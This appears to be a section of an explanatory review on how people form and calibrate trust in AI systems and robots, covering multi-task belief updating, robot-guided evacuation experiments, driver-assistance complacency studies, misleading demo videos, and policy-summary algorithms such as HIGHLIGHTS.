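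Current models answer most of these questions correctly, so repeating the study would require harder ones, and the ranking of the eight models is out of date. The paper's lasting contribution is its argument that how reliable a system is in use depends on where people believe it works.

### From one task to the next

Vafa and colleagues showed each person a single answer before asking about the next question. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave people longer experience with one assistant. They had 240 Americans do three tasks with the help of what appeared to be a single AI system: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that 30% were right on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

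Each task had ten trials, and the order of the tasks varied between participants. On every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one. They also estimated, as a percentage, how likely the assistant was to be right next time. The researchers could compare these estimates with the assistant's actual accuracy across all 7,200 trials.

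Beliefs carried over from one task to the next. A person who finished a task with a belief 10 points higher than someone else's started the next task about 3 points higher, or 4 points in a simpler analysis. Part of this link could come from temperament, since an optimist will give high figures at the end of one task and at the start of the next even if she learns nothing in between. People more inclined to trust automation did start each task with higher beliefs. The 3-point estimate allows for some of these differences between people.

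The assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task is better evidence because it depended on the randomly assigned task order, not on anyone's temperament. It predicted people's starting beliefs in the next task, but only through their belief at the end of the previous one. Once the analysis included that belief, accuracy had no further predictive value. So people seem to have carried an impression of the assistant from one task to the next. But each accuracy level always belonged to the same task, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a poor record from the effect of having just done the grammar task.

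### The Beta-Binomial benchmark

To judge how much people learned within a task, Biswas and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner. In the *Beta-Binomial model*, a belief about a success rate works like a record of imaginary past attempts, with α successes and β failures. The expected success rate is α/(α + β). Each real success adds 1 to α, and each real failure adds 1 to β. The starting total α + β (n₀ in the paper) measures how firmly a person holds her initial belief, because one more attempt changes the expected rate less when the record is long. The formula used earlier for the robot arm and the plastic bottle, (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), is the case where α and β both start at 1.

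The researchers worked out each person's n₀ by asking what she would believe if the next answer turned out right, and what if it turned out wrong. Suppose a user starts at 70%, and says that a right answer would raise this to 75% and a wrong one lower it to about 58%. Those three figures fit α = 3.5 and β = 1.5, because 3.5/5 = 70%, 4.5/6 = 75% and 3.5/6 ≈ 58%. Her n₀ is 5. If the first answer is wrong, her belief should change by

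(0 − 0.70)/(5 + 1) ≈ −0.117,

or about 12 points, which takes her to 58%. Participants moved in the right direction, but on average only 0.52 times as far as the model prescribes. At that rate she would stop at 64%.

Slow learning also makes a user's beliefs about different tasks too similar. If she starts at 70% and sees the assistant get three of ten grammar questions right, an ideal learner in her place would end at (3.5 + 3)/(5 + 10), or 43%. After nine of ten correct answers on picture questions, the ideal learner would end at 83%. A user who moves only 0.52 times as far ends at 56% and 77%. The assistant's accuracy on the two tasks differs by 60 points, the ideal learner's beliefs by 40 and the user's by only 21. She overtrusts the assistant on grammar and undertrusts it on pictures, which is the same lack of resolution that Ana showed at railway crossings. If she then started a third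 task, her initial belief would be only 6 to 9 points higher after the picture questions than after the grammar questions.

The estimate of 0.52 depends on people's forecasts of their own reactions. For the first answer in a task, the ideal step is the change the person predicted she would make, so the result partly means that people revised their beliefs less than they had predicted. Many forecasts made little sense. For instance, some people expected to trust the assistant less after a right answer. The strictest analysis used 3,430 revisions, about half as many as the most inclusive one. Looser rules gave similar rates, between 0.47 and 0.49. But if the forecasts are a noisy measure of how firmly people held their beliefs, the estimated rate could be well below 1 even for people who learn perfectly.

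### Should a rational user start afresh?

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would carry nothing over from one task to an unrelated one, and they call the carryover irrational. This benchmark seems too strict because all three tasks involved the same assistant. A user who sees it fail at grammar has learned something about who built it and how well. Before the second task, she can't know that the researchers set the assistant's accuracy separately for each task.

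How much she should carry over depends on how closely accuracy on one task goes with accuracy on another. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be an assistant's accuracy on two tasks, and let ρ be the correlation between them across all the assistants she might have been given. If accuracy varies equally widely on both tasks and the relationship between them is linear, her expectation for the second task should be

μ₂ + ρ × (her current estimate of θ₁ − μ₁),

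where μ₁ and μ₂ are what she expected on each task before she saw anything. Starting afresh is right only if ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.35, a belief that is 10 points higher after the first task should raise her starting belief in the second by 3.5 points, which is about what participants did. If ρ is 0.7, they carried over too little.

For language models, ρ is surely above zero, since stronger models beat weaker ones on most kinds of question. The same probably holds for robots, which is why success rates on related tasks are informative at all. But the right amount of carryover depends on why the robot failed. A weak gripper affects every lifting task, whereas a robot that puts the wrong object in the bin may still lift well. A single carryover figure for three very different tasks can't show whether people make such distinctions.

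The experiment shows that people extend their impressions from one task to another, but not that they do so too much. To test that, researchers would have to draw assistants at random from a realistic range, measure ρ, and compare it with how much people carry over. If people carried over as much between unrelated tasks as between closely related ones, that would be a clear error whatever the average.

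People in this experiment generalised from grammar to travel, while most of those in Vafa and colleagues' pilot did not change their beliefs after seeing an answer to an unrelated question. The amount of evidence could explain the difference. A single wrong answer would lower the belief of the user in our example by 6 points on the same task and by about 2 on the next. Someone giving a rough percentage may not report a 2-point change, but after ten answers the change is large enough to show up.

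People sometimes extend a bad impression of one system to unrelated ones. Biswas and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Richardson and others in which people who had dealt with one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones. They also cite 2025 work by Manoli and others in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully thought worse of AIs in general, and generalised in this way more than they did about humans. The case for generalising is weaker here, because products from different makers need not share any faults. A household that has put away a clumsy robot may still decline a better one from another company.

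Participants in the three-task experiment were more likely to let the assistant answer when they believed it was accurate. By the paper's estimates, a belief of 80% rather than 50% was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of handing over the question. An earlier task has a much smaller influence on this decision. Two people whose beliefs differ by 40 points after the first task would start the second 12 to 17 points apart, and the more trusting person's odds of handing over a question would be about 1.2 to 1.3 times as high.

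### Following a robot that has already gone wrong

In an experiment at Georgia Tech, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead each participant to a meeting room and then staged a fire (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*). All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot's directions during the emergency, although half of them had seen it guide them badly a few minutes before.

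In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled a robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. In runs where it performed badly, the robot went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it found the right room. The participant then closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit in red, and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The participant had come in by a different door, which had exit signs.

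The researchers had expected people to abandon a robot that had guided them badly, but all 13 people in that situation followed it. Even with this small sample, the result suggests, at 95% confidence, that at least 79% of such people would follow the robot. According to Ubergizmo (2016), 30 people took part, and the figure of 26 excludes two who were dropped from the analysis for unrelated reasons and two who stayed in the meeting room.

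Further runs tested more blatant failures. In some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. In others, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture during the emergency. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. If the 42 include the 26 from the earlier runs, 11 of the 16 people in these further runs followed it.

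People who play through guidance tasks on a computer do generalise from one task to the next. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people looked for the exit of a virtual maze twice, each time with the option of a robot guide. Some of the robots went straight to the exit within 30 seconds. Others took 90 seconds by a roundabout route, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. When the robot had guided people poorly in the first round, the share who trusted it in the second fell by 53%. Trust was closely correlated with the choice to use the robot again.

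In the maze, people repeated the same task under the same conditions, so they had little need to generalise. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual evacuation that is closer to the staged fire. A robot led people to a meeting room, with or without mistakes, and an emergency followed. Then either the robot led them towards an exit or a chain of stationary robots pointed the way. Some people also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction.

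| Situation | Followed, no earlier mistake | Followed, earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Robot leads, crowd runs the other way | 45% | under 12% |
| Robots point, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robots point, crowd runs the other way | 2% | 3% |

The mistake on the way to the meeting room had a modest effect on what people did in the emergency when the robot led and nothing contradicted it, and a large effect when a crowd was running the other way. This pattern fits the idea that reliance has a threshold. A mistake alone may not lower trust enough to change someone's choice until there is further evidence against the robot. When hardly anyone follows the robot to begin with, as in the last row, a mistake can't reduce that number much further.

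The same reasoning may explain the staged fire. Everyone followed the robot whether or not it had erred earlier, so the experiment couldn't detect a loss of trust too small to change their choice. The alternative also looked bad, because the hallway they had come in through was full of smoke. Suppose a participant thought the hallway had a 50% chance of being safe, and the robot's earlier detour had cut her trust in it to lead her out safely from 95% to 60%. She should still follow the robot, even though she had generalised a great deal from its failure.

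She might also have seen little reason to connect the two tasks, since the robot did eventually reach the meeting room and, according to its label, its real job was emergencies. Or she may not have considered its record at all. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency, and Wagner points out that fear can impair judgement. Some participants may also have guessed that the fire was staged, in which case they risked nothing by following the robot's apparent directions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and they have different implications. If smoke and alarms stop people from using what they know, showing them more of a robot's failures beforehand won't help.

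Later work confirms that people follow robots during evacuations, but doesn't settle why. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023), researchers set off an unexpected smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. When so many people comply, an earlier failure would have to damage trust badly to change anyone's behaviour. Wagner reports that attempts to confirm simulation findings with physical robots have had mixed results, so the 15-point effect of a mistake in the virtual building may not hold in a real one.

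People also have to notice a failure before they can generalise from it. While designing the maze, Robinette and colleagues tried out a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was and then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another robot kept bumping into a wall near the exit, and participants didn't realise that it was stuck. In the staged fire, according to Georgia Tech, people questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) quotes the researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". A robot can give that signal only if it can detect its own failure, and a robot that is directing people to a blocked room has not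 detected its mistake.

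## What does everyday exposure lead people to believe?

In the experiments so far, researchers decided what people would see. Outside the laboratory, a car owner mostly sees her own commute, which contains few critical states, and someone who has never seen a humanoid robot in person sees the videos its maker posts online to impress viewers. Nobody designed either sample to give people an accurate idea of the machine.

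### Half an hour of good driving

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested what drivers do when a car that has driven well meets something it can't handle. On a Swedish test track, 76 people supervised a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, although a safety driver in the back seat was in control. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, describe the set-up in detail. Before setting off, all the drivers learned that they had to step in when needed because the system had limits, with examples that included objects in the lane. Sixty learned this in classroom training and the other 16 in writing.

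They then followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. At the end, the lead car suddenly changed lanes, revealing a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres, or about three seconds, ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

Although reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Nine of the 30 drivers who also had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. None of the 21 who crashed braked, about half never began to steer, and 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

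The drivers had no grounds for that expectation, because they met no stationary object in the lane during the half hour. Half an hour is a short sample even of ordinary road. If we treat each minute as an independent trial, 30 minutes without a fault cannot rule out a rate of about one fault every ten minutes. The drivers also had better evidence, since the researchers had told them what the car could not do, but this was not enough for more than a quarter of them.

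We can't tell how much of the participants' confidence came from the half hour of driving, because all 76 had the same drive and none encountered the object in the first minute for comparison. Some may have already believed that a modern car stops for obstacles.

The drivers also rated how far they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, and of the 26 with low trust, none did. But they gave these ratings after the event, and having just steered around a bag could have led a driver to say she had never trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link only as an association.

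The timing of the drivers' reactions is harder to dismiss. The object was briefly visible over a crest 11 seconds before the drivers reached it, then the lead car hid it again. High-trust and low-trust drivers both first looked surprised about 7.5 seconds before reaching it. The low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before. It seems that both groups noticed the danger equally early, but the high-trust drivers waited longer for the car to deal with it.

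In *Do you trust me?*, people spent a couple of hours in an apparently automated car on public roads before a hazard suddenly appeared and the car swerved around it. Most did not intervene, and the researchers took this as a sign of trust, though they had not measured trust directly. Not intervening was the right response there because the car avoided the hazard itself, but on the Volvo track it caused a crash. A driver may have about three seconds to work out whether the car will avoid a hazard.

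### A month with driver assistance

Longer studies follow people in ordinary traffic. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, describes two that it conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo for four weeks with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance but requires the driver's hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more often with the system on than without it.

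According to *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the researchers split the volunteers into groups of ten, ten and nine because Volvo updated the software during the study. The first two groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first, as one would expect if uneventful driving made them complacent. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports a similar change in an earlier trial with the same system. Members of the third group were distracted more than 30% of the time from the start and stayed that way, so a month of smooth driving can't be the reason. They had newer software, and IIHS had also recruited them for driving a lot on highways, so it's hard to say why they differed from the other groups.

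In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation were given a Tesla to drive. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the car reminded them to pay attention 3,858 times, or roughly once every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of reminders rose by 26%, but the rate at which they escalated into sterner warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the reminders and how to silence them by nudging the wheel. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more in the seconds around each reminder.

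These drivers learned quickly because they had thousands of examples and saw the result of each nudge immediately. A month of driving doesn't give them comparable experience with stationary cars or railway crossings. People can therefore become expert in the parts of a system they encounter every few miles but still know little about its dangerous failures, and they may not notice this gap.

Not all the evidence points towards inattention. The AAA Foundation, which studies road safety, measured drivers' workload by having them respond to a repeated signal as fast as they could. Their workload was higher with partial automation than without it, and the researchers suggest that they may have been paying more attention to their surroundings. Some of the extra effort could also have gone into working out what the car was doing. In WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete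 safety data still years out* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said that these systems can make driving safer, though he worries that they encourage distraction.

Uneventful use can also raise trust among people who supervise other machines. In a study by Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, people watched video of a simulated robot feeding a pet. As the robot kept doing its job, trust rose rapidly and people made fewer calls to check on it, according to the editorial in Jeon, Park and colleagues' *Contextualized Affective Interactions with Robots* (2021). Checking less often is reasonable when a robot has proved reliable, but Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot's hardware may wear out while its owner's confidence grows. They consider an owner who has been through many routine handovers the most important case of overtrust, and one that researchers cannot observe in single-session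 experiments.

A failure interrupts this growth in trust, but perhaps only briefly. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had people make three drives in a simulator with automation that allowed them to do other things until the car asked for help. Trust dropped at once when the automation failed, then recovered fully. People also watched the road more during the failure and less again as soon as it ended. This return to trust is sensible if the fault was temporary, but not if it revealed a kind of road that the car can't handle, because later good driving on other roads doesn't show that the car can now handle that kind.

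### Overtrust or boredom?

A camera in a car records much the same behaviour whether or not the driver trusts the automation too much. A driver who looks at her phone may believe that the car doesn't need her, or she may be bored and know that she is taking a risk. She may also be thinking about something else while her eyes are on the road. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* explains that people lose track of the traffic both by taking up other activities and by daydreaming unintentionally when the driving is monotonous.

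The remedy depends on the cause. A driver who overtrusts the car at railway crossings needs to learn how it behaves there. A driver who already knows this but has stopped watching because nothing has happened for an hour needs something to keep her alert, or a car that doesn't need her to watch.

The Volvo experiment comes closest to separating overtrust from inattention, though it doesn't do so completely. Drivers who looked away were reminded to watch the road, and some still crashed, mostly while expecting the car to act. But an analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Overtrust may have caused the inattention, or inattention may have made them slower to understand what they saw. The IIHS studies measured behaviour that fits either explanation, so they are better evidence about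 reliance than about what drivers believe.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two real-world crashes from early 2024 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In both, a Ford hit a stopped vehicle at night at over 70 mph while using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Neither the driver nor the car braked. Moments earlier, a car ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicle, much as the lead car did on the Volvo track. The NTSB judged that both situations were probably beyond what the Fords' collision-avoidance systems could handle.

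In San Antonio, the NTSB found that the driver was distracted by the car's central screen and relied too much on the automation. He looked away repeatedly, but his brief glances at the road reset the timer on the car's distraction alarm. In Philadelphia, the NTSB found that the driver failed to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the system. She was also driving about 27 mph over the limit. Overreliance here describes the drivers' behavior, and both could have relied on the automation this way without believing that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The Philadelphia driver might also have crashed in a car with no automation.

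### What a demonstration video leaves out

People who have never used a robot often know it from videos. A video can show a real robot doing a real task and still give a poor idea of its reliability, partly because the maker chooses which take to publish. Suppose a robot has a 20% chance of folding a shirt on each attempt. If its maker films 20 attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds, and the maker will show people a successful one.

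Such a clip gives a viewer little information about how often the robot succeeds. If she starts by considering every success rate equally likely, she expects a 50% success rate. By the formula used earlier for the robot arm, seeing it succeed on the first take, or on a randomly chosen one, should raise her estimate to 67%. If she knows that the maker filmed 20 attempts and would have posted any success, the clip should raise her estimate only to 52%.

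Cuts hide even more failures when the task is long. If a robot gets each step of an eight-step chore right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole chore in one go only about 17% of the time. But if the maker can cut between steps, ten attempts at single steps will on average supply all the footage. Speeding up the film conceals how long the robot takes and shortens its pauses, though it doesn't change the success rate. At ten times normal speed, a robot that needs 20 minutes to clear a table seems to need two.

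In a prepared scene, people see a robot act in only one situation, or a few very similar ones. Sergey Levine, a computer scientist and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, makes this point in *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*. Pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any room is much harder than pouring one glass on camera, and Levine considers it harder than a backflip on stage. A single demonstration therefore gives little evidence of whether the robot has the general skill.

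A video of a robot operated remotely by a person gives no evidence about the robot's policy. It shows what the arms and motors can do under human control, which an engineer may find useful. In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video of the company's Optimus robot folding a shirt. He then added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously, and implied that it also needed a fixed table and a box with only one shirt in it. Viewers who missed the follow-up could easily have drawn conclusions about the robot's policy, which played no part in the folding.

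A company can call a robot autonomous even when the robot isn't choosing its own actions. The newsletter article *Inside the Robot Mind* discusses a kung-fu performance by humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree, which called it fully autonomous. According to the article, the robots were replaying moves recorded from people while a controller kept them balanced. Nobody was steering them, but they weren't perceiving an opponent or choosing their kicks. The article contrasts this with a Boston Dynamics video of a humanoid slowly slotting engine covers into place. Someone who wanted a robot for a factory would learn more from that video, though it is less exciting to watch.

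Viewers mostly don't know how a promotional clip was filmed. In Violette and colleagues' study, people grew confident in a robot arm without knowing that a person was operating it, but they watched plain recordings and only had to predict how the arm would do on the same task. A closer test would show everyone the same promotional clip, tell some viewers that it was a first take and others that it was the best of 20 takes or that the robot was remotely operated, and ask how likely the robot would be to manage the job in their own kitchen. The research on selective sampling gives some reason to hope that people would use this information if they had it.

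### From one performance to general competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued for years that such demonstrations mislead people even when nothing about them is staged. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) is an early version of the argument. According to the law he states in the later *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in areas that seem related, and their estimates are usually far too high.

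In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks explains that we use a person's performance at one task to judge how well they would do at others. This works among people, because someone who can fold a shirt neatly can nearly always put it in a drawer, but it is a mistake to apply the same rule to a machine.

The formula for carrying a belief from one task to another shows how large the mistake could be. Suppose a robot folds shirts 30 points better than a viewer expected. If she assumes its skills are as closely related as a person's, with a correlation of, say, 0.7, she will raise her expectation of its dishwasher-loading by 21 points. If the true correlation for robots is 0.2, she should raise it by only 6. She then overtrusts the robot by 15 points at loading a dishwasher, which she has never seen it do, even though she judged its shirt-folding correctly.

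Brooks thinks a humanoid body makes matters worse. He describes a robot's appearance as a promise about what it can do, and says a human shape implies that it can do everything a human can. Pagliarani and colleagues cite evidence that exposure to fictional robots raises people's expectations of real ones. They also warn that makers of home robots combine friendly faces and soft fabrics with curated videos, so that people trust the product before they have seen what it can do.

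Brooks draws on decades of building robots rather than on measurements of viewers, but the earlier experiments with the four-room grid and with language models support the core of his argument. They don't fully support his view that people nearly always err by overestimating the machine, because a viewer who infers general competence from one performance should also conclude from one clumsy fall that a robot is useless. If people mostly overestimate robots, part of the reason may be that makers mostly show them successes.

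The size of the error also depends on how robots work, which is changing. If one policy learns many household tasks together and uses the same skills in all of them, success at one becomes better evidence about the rest. Viewers could then become more accurate even if they judge robots the same way as before.

Even a demonstration without tricks can be a long way from a product. Brooks first rode in one of Waymo's self-driving cars on a Californian freeway in 2012. Thirteen years later, he could still take such a ride in only a handful of American cities, and only within set areas. In the subtitle of his talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) warns that demo videos are not sufficient, but he opens the talk by calling this a golden age for putting robots to work.

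### Failures in the news

News coverage is selective in the opposite direction, because robotaxi trips that injure somebody get reported and ordinary trips don't. Waymo has had few enough serious crashes that an attentive reader could hear about every one without ever hearing about an ordinary trip. A story about a crash may also omit the mileage the reader would need to work out a failure rate.

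Someone who only reads about a failure also doesn't see what happens afterwards. The drivers in the simulator regained their trust because they kept driving and the automation worked again. A reader gets no such evidence, and if the story puts her off trying the system, her low opinion can last, as it did for the households that put their robots away.

Flattering videos may also contribute to undertrust. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a robot's faults disappoint people more if they started with high expectations. A customer who bought a robot because of a flawless video could therefore give up on it sooner than one who expected some broken plates.

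However, a low opinion of a robot doesn't always make people cautious. In an experiment that Pagliarani and colleagues describe, a visibly faulty home robot asked participants to do things that were irreversible or invaded someone's privacy. Participants rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy but still complied.

Publicity about crashes does not necessarily reduce use either. According to Ford's *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge* (2026), use of the system rose by 88% in 2025, the year after the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. Much of this rise reflects the number of cars with the system, which grew by about 70% to 1.22 million, but there is no sign that use collapsed. Many owners may never have heard of the crashes, and the figures leave out anyone who bought a different car because of them.

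Comparing how far users and non-users trust a system does not isolate the effect of first-hand experience, because people choose whether to use it. Suppose half of a city's people trust robotaxis at 80 on a scale of 100 and the other half at 40. Half of the first group and a tenth of the second try one, and riding doesn't change anyone's trust. A survey would then find average trust of 73 among riders and 54 among everyone else, a 19-point gap that experience did not cause. The gap would be wider if people who had a bad ride stopped using the service and the survey counted only current customers.

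Comparisons between users of different systems have the same weakness. Streetsblog (2022) reports on a study in which drivers with Cadillac's Super Cruise or Tesla's Autopilot were more likely than those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist to take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. The researchers pointed to advertisements in which Super Cruise drivers clap along to a song, and to the name Autopilot, which suggests more than the system can do. Both may well have an influence, but buyers who want to drive hands-free may also pick a car that allows it. Super Cruise permits hands-free driving for long stretches, so taking one's hands off the wheel is not in itself a sign of overtrust.

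Researchers can get better evidence by following the same people from before their first ride, and better evidence still by randomly choosing who gets a ride. The IIHS studies took the first approach, lending cars to volunteers and comparing each group's later weeks with its first. But people frightened by a news story about automated cars probably wouldn't volunteer to spend a month with one.

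## Which states should people be shown, and does showing them help?

Someone who wants viewers to judge a robot policy accurately can choose which states to show them, whereas a commuter sees only what is on her route and a robot's maker mostly publishes what will impress people. Researchers call a short set of states or clips chosen to help viewers judge accurately a *policy summary*. In the earlier notation, whoever makes a summary sets q(s), the frequency with which viewers see each state, and deliberately makes it differ from the deployment distribution.

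The ten critical states in Huang and colleagues' driving experiment were a summary of this kind. In the same year, *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) presented an algorithm that later researchers have often used as a baseline. Its premise is that people won't watch a full recording. A self-driving car may spend an hour in a traffic jam, and a viewer may give up or stop paying attention before the car does anything informative.

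### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

HIGHLIGHTS scores the importance of each state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a.

HIGHLIGHTS scores a state by how much the policy expects to lose by taking the worst action instead of the best. It gives 1,100 to the earlier state in which one of 200 steering angles hits a barrier. Huang and colleagues' rule underrates that state, giving it only 5.5, because it uses the average action instead of the worst. But HIGHLIGHTS can overrate states. If a policy has hundreds of possible actions, one is nearly always terrible, so almost every state gets a high score even if no sensible policy would consider that action.

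The algorithm works through simulated runs of the policy as follows:

1. Compute I(s) at every step.
2. Add the current state if the summary still has room. If it is full, add the state only if it is more important than the least important one there, and drop that one.
3. Save a clip around each chosen state, so that viewers can see what led up to it and what came of it.
4. Wait a fixed number of steps before considering another state, so that clips don't overlap.

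In their experiments, Amir and Amir allowed five clips of 40 steps each, taken from 50 simulated games. Each clip ended ten steps after the important state, and the algorithm waited 50 steps before it could select another. If a fairly important state enters the summary and a far more important one follows 20 steps later, the summary therefore omits the second, because the algorithm is still waiting and the clip has already ended.

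The most important states often look alike, so Amir and Amir also made a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV that favours variety. Suppose the budget is two clips, and a car meets these three states in order, far enough apart for the algorithm to consider each:

| State | Q(brake) | Q(hold speed) | Q(speed up) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist ahead | 80 | 50 | −40 | 120 |
| Train from the left | 90 | −50 | −80 | 170 |
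| Train from the right | 90 | −60 | −90 | 180 |

Both versions start by filling the summary with the cyclist and the first train. When the second train comes, basic HIGHLIGHTS compares its score of 180 with the lowest score in the summary, the cyclist's 120. It replaces the cyclist with the second train, so viewers see two trains. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state only with the most similar one in the summary, which is the first train, with a score of 170. Since 180 is higher, the second train replaces the first, and viewers see one train and one cyclist.

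Neither version selects states by how well the policy acts in them. Amir and Amir compare their summaries to the highlight videos that scouting agencies make of athletes, but note that those videos tend to show only successes, while a policy summary should also include failures.

A seller could still use the algorithm to produce a flattering summary. Policy A fails in 5% of critical states and policy B in 40%, so a summary of five independent critical states has a 77% chance of being clean, meaning it shows no failures, for A and an 8% chance for B. A buyer who initially thinks A and B equally likely should therefore be 91% sure that she has A after seeing a clean summary. But if the seller of B generates 20 summaries, there is an 80% chance that at least one is clean and can be published. If the buyer knows that sellers do this, a clean summary should leave her only about 55% sure. She would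 be better off if an outsider ran the algorithm once, with settings fixed in advance.

### Choosing a Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with a version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase them. Eating a power pellet lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time. The researchers trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and these scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively.

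Forty people compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. Everyone judged all three pairs with HIGHLIGHTS summaries, with random clips, and with clips from the first moments of play. Each comparison used the same kind of clip for both agents. The researchers hid the agents' scores.

People made more correct choices with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random clips. The odds ratio was 2.38, which would take someone from 60% correct to 78%. The advantage over clips of the first moments was much larger, with an odds ratio of 12.09, which would take someone from 40% correct to 89%. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one pair, the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any clips, while the best and the worst were easy to tell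 apart even with random ones.

Seeing the first moments misled people most when they compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest comparison. Participants often described the best agent as a risk-taker, and the researchers suspect that it took more risks early in the game. A passenger who judges a car by its first few minutes could similarly mistake a skilful manoeuvre for a reckless one.

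A second experiment, with 48 new people, replaced the first moments with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the diverse version. Compared with random clips, the odds ratio was 3.06 for the basic version and 5.15 for the diverse one. The diverse version did significantly better than the basic one only for the two weaker agents (odds ratio 4.2, p = 0.007). Random clips did worse in two separate samples, so this evidence is stronger than that from the driving experiment. But both samples judged the same three agents in one game.

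Some people explained that they had relied on how much of the maze an agent had already cleared, which partly revealed the score that the researchers had hidden. With the diverse summaries, many preferred the 400-game agent to the 200-game agent because one clip showed a ghost catching the 200-game agent. They were right about which agent was better, but one capture in five clips is a poor guide to how often ghosts catch an agent, and an unlucky clip could make a good agent look bad. Amir and Amir acknowledge that viewers may give such events too much weight, and recommend telling them how likely each state is. For example, a caption could say that the car meets a train at a crossing once in 5,000 miles, so that viewers can weight the clip accordingly.

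Viewers also don't seem to know how much they have learned from a summary. For the pair where HIGHLIGHTS had its clearest advantage in the first experiment, people were no more confident with it than with random clips. In the second experiment, people again chose better with HIGHLIGHTS, but confidence didn't differ between the two kinds of summary. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

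### When the policy is a poor judge of importance

Like Huang and colleagues' method, HIGHLIGHTS relies on the policy's own Q-values, which can be wrong. Participants rated HIGHLIGHTS summaries as significantly more helpful than random clips only for the best agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the weaker agents may have had fewer skills to show, so any clips of them looked much the same, or that their Q-values may have been less accurate, so HIGHLIGHTS picked the wrong moments. If the second explanation is right, summaries work worst for the policies that people most need to be warned about.

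One remedy they propose is to combine the importance scores of several agents. This would put a railway crossing into the summary of a car that has never learned about trains, if some of the other agents had.

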